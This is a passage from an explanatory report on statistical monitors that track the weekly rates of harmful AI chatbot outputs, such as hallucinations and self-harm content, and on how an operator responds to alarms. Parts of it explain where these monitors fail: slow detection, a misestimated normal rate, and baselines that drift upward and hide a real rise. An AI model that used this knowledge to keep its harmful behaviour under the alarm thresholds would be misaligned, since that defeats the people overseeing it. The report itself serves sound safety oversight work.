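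glide's simulated chatbot shows both the benefit and the delay. With a steady hallucination rate of 28 percent and a limit of 30 percent, a fresh confidence interval each week gave four false alarms in 50 weeks, while an anytime-valid monitor gave none. In a second simulation the rate began to climb after week 15 and passed the limit in week 18, but the monitor raised no alarm until week 38, when the rate was about 55 percent. It tests the average since launch, which the early good weeks hold down. It was slow even though its setting allowed a 30 percent chance of a false alarm.

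### When the normal rate is uncertain

All these methods need a normal rate, and for a new model that rate comes from a prior. The operator can also put a prior on the raised rate, instead of choosing 15, and average the likelihood ratio over it. The result is a Bayes factor. The 5 percent guarantee still holds if the normal rate is exactly right. With a broad Gamma(3, 0.2) prior, whose mean is 15, the first week's threshold rises from 12 to 13. Bu and colleagues list 10, 20 and 30 as common cut-offs for a Bayes factor.

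An error in the normal rate does more damage. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that the usual Poisson form of MaxSPRT assumes the reference rate is known without error. If the operator assumes 5 but the model's normal rate is 7, the anytime-valid test has a 5.3 percent chance of a false alarm in the first week, which is more than it should have over all time. MaxSPRT would typically give a false alarm after about 12 weeks, and the CUSUM with a reference of 7 would give one about every four months.

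Accumulating data makes this problem worse, because a small error in the estimated normal rate adds up each week. With a Gamma(20, 4) prior, uncertainty about the rate barely widens the range of plausible counts for one week, but over ten weeks it nearly doubles the standard deviation of the total count, from 7 to 13.

One remedy is a conditional form of MaxSPRT, which allows for uncertainty in the expected counts. *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) derives exact critical values for it. A simpler remedy is to test against a high estimate of the normal rate, such as the 95th percentile of Gamma(20, 4), which is about 7 per week. Testing a rate of 15 per week against 7 raises the number of harmful outputs that would trigger an alert in the first week from 12 to 15. The test's false-alarm guarantee covers every normal rate up to 7.

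The same weakness affects monitors for single conversations. Schirmer and colleagues describe one that compares how likely a series of safety scores would be if the answer were correct with how likely it would be if the answer were incorrect. The operator has to estimate those probabilities from examples, so the guarantee is no longer exact and holds only with high probability.

### Drift and overdispersion

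Even a well-estimated normal rate may change during a model's deployment. In OpenAI's data, rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than between models. But for the categories that varied most, Williams and colleagues found more variation between models, so a new release can still bring the largest jumps.

Some of the variation between weeks must be chance. The GPT-5 sample had about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. At GPT-5's self-harm rate of 5.6 per 100,000, an average week would contain less than one case, so the measured rate would vary even if the true rate stayed constant. The finding is more convincing for common behaviours such as fabricating facts, which would appear about 70 times in a week of the GPT-5.2 sample.

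If the true rate does move from week to week, the counts are overdispersed, meaning their variance is larger than the Poisson value. If the weekly rate has mean m and standard deviation s, the variance of the count is m + s². Suppose the normal rate has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 30 percent of that, or 1.5. The variance is then 7.25 instead of 5, and a threshold of 11 gives a false alarm in 3.5 percent of weeks instead of 1.4 percent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year rises from 52 to 84 percent. A threshold of 13 would cut the weekly chance to 1 percent.

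Grading more turns makes a Poisson threshold less reliable. If the operator graded a million turns a week, it would expect 50 harmful outputs, and a Poisson calculation would give a false-alarm rate of 1.3 percent for a threshold of 67. But with the same 30 percent variation in the rate of harmful outputs, about one normal week in six would reach 67. The operator should therefore measure the variance of its weekly counts and use a negative binomial distribution if the variance clearly exceeds the mean.

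Another response to drift is to recalculate the normal rate every week from recent data, but this can hide the kind of rise the alarm is meant to catch. Suppose the operator uses the average of the previous eight weeks, and the rate rises by 3 percent a week. After 37 weeks the rate has tripled to 15, but the calculated normal rate is 13.2 and the threshold has risen to 23. The chance of an alarm that week is 3 percent, compared with 88 percent for a fixed threshold of 11. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) makes the same criticism of methods that keep readjusting a score cut-off, since they can adapt to a harmful change without revealing it. The operator can still update the normal rate for short-term checks if it also checks against a fixed tolerance limit.

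Changes in record-keeping can look like drift too. When the Vaccine Safety Datalink tested its system on old data, a newer whooping-cough vaccine seemed to cause more seizures than the one it had replaced, although trials had suggested the opposite. Davis explains that the health plans had probably become better at recording seizures. The difference reversed once the team adjusted for the trend. An operator that improves its grader could likewise mistake better detection for a rise in harmful outputs.

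### Many harms at once

An operator that tracks 20 harms can limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Setting a very strict threshold for each harm would also reduce false alarms, but the operator would then miss many real rises.

The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each harm, the operator calculates the chance of a count at least as high as this week's if the harm is occurring at its normal rate, then sorts these chances from smallest to largest. With 20 harms and a false discovery rate of 10 percent, the operator compares the smallest chance with 0.5 percent, the next with 1 percent, the third with 1.5 percent and so on. The operator then finds the last harm in the list whose chance is at or below its percentage, and investigates that harm and every harm before it.

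Suppose each harm has a normal rate of 5, and this week three of them have counts of 12, 11 and 11. At the normal rate, the chances of counts at least that high are 0.55, 1.4 and 1.4 percent. The third passes, so the operator investigates all three. If only one harm had a high count, 12 would not have been enough to trigger an investigation. The procedure assumes that the harms are independent or tend to rise together, which is roughly true of some related harms in OpenAI's data but not all.

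One version handles tests that arrive over time. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) uses it to check whether an automatic classification of posts is still accurate. Each test gets a share of the total false-alarm allowance, and the share grows with the number of earlier alarms. If the allowance is 10 percent and the second test's basic share is a quarter of that, the likelihood ratio must reach 40 to raise an alarm. If the first test raised an alarm, the second test's share doubles and a ratio of 20 is enough.

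Drug-safety databases use gamma-Poisson shrinkage, which the statistician William DuMouchel developed in the 1990s for reports of side effects to the FDA. It estimates the ratio of the observed to the expected count for every combination of drug and side effect, with a shared gamma prior that the database itself supplies. For AI harms, a Gamma(4, 4) prior would have a mean of 1, which represents no change. The shrunken ratio is

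(4 + observed count) / (4 + expected count).

| Harm | Expected | Observed | Raw ratio | Shrunken ratio | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 50 | 75 | 1.5 | 1.46 | 1.20 |
| Rare | 0.5 | 2 | 4.0 | 1.33 | 0.58 |

If investigators ranked the harms by raw ratio, they would look at the rare harm first, based on two events. Ranking by lower bound puts the common harm first, because its rise is very unlikely to be chance. This order makes sense when the harms are similarly severe. Harms for which one event is enough to justify an alert should be left out of both shrinkage and the false-discovery calculation.

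### When to reset after an update

A new model needs a new baseline. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* tested this by replacing the small language model in a question-answering system with a smaller one. The new model's miss rate was 8.9 percent after calibration on fresh data, below the 10 percent target, but 15.4 percent with the old model's scores.

The operator doesn't have to restart its allowance for false alarms each time it updates the model. With a fresh 5 percent allowance for each of 12 updates a year, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 46 percent. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* kept a single allowance when the model changed. The false alarm rate stayed within the 5 percent limit, and the monitor detected real drift after the change in more than 92 percent of simulated runs. The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, so the figures may not apply to a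 public chatbot.

A full model release is a reason to set a new normal rate for a CUSUM from the new prior and restart the sum, but a minor change to the system prompt is not. If small changes came every week and the operator reset the sum each time, the chart would carry over nothing from earlier weeks and would be no better than a single-week threshold. The operator should instead record the date of each change, so that an investigator can see what happened just before a rise. The operator should also not reset a sum that is already close to the alarm level, because the cause of the rise may persist after the update.

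Risk is higher after a release, so the new sum can start above zero. With a reference of 9 and an alarm at 4, starting the sum at 2 instead of zero shortens the average delay before an alarm from 3.6 to 2.8 weeks when the rate is 10. At the normal rate, a sum that starts at 2 has only a 1.5 percent chance of causing a false alarm before it first returns to zero.

### What an alarm should set in motion

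An early signal can disappear as more data arrive. Gandhi and colleagues mention the shingles vaccine Shingrix, which early in its use seemed to raise fivefold the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, but the increase did not last. Only a third of the studies they reviewed followed rapid checks with a more rigorous evaluation. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* recommends a large, well-designed study after a rapid signal, because rapid checks can adjust for few other explanations.

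An AI operator can usually investigate faster, because it can read the outputs themselves. A sensible order is:

1. Confirm the labels, the number of turns graded and the version of the grader.
2. Read the harmful outputs and look for a shared cause, such as one user, one product or one copied request.
3. Compare the date of the rise with changes to the model, system prompt, tools and traffic.
4. Grade a fresh random sample, larger than the usual one, to see whether the rise persists.
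5. Fix the cause, restrict the affected feature or restore the previous version, depending on the severity of the harm and the strength of the evidence.

For a grave harm, the operator should apply the restriction first. In every case, the operator should decide before launch who will respond to an alarm and by when, because a busy team can easily put it off until the next week.

Late labels complicate the first step. The Vaccine Safety Datalink has waited 12 weeks for records to become nearly complete, but an AI operator can't wait that long. If reviewers have read only 80 percent of a week's flags, chosen at random, the operator can compare the count with an expected 4 instead of 5. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* shows that events found late can be added to the next count without increasing false alarms. Events that later turn out not to be real are a bigger problem because they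 may already have triggered an alarm, which is another reason to count only confirmed flags.

A user's complaint or other evidence from outside the chart can also start an investigation. According to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*, individual case reports from Israel and the United States gave the first signal that some COVID-19 vaccines could cause heart inflammation in young men. Researchers then used planned rapid checks to examine the possible link.

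After the investigation, the operator should reset the sum only if the operator has fixed the cause or shown that the alarm was false. If the rate has settled at a higher level and nobody knows why, whoever approves the tolerance limit should decide whether to accept that level as normal and record the reason for the decision.
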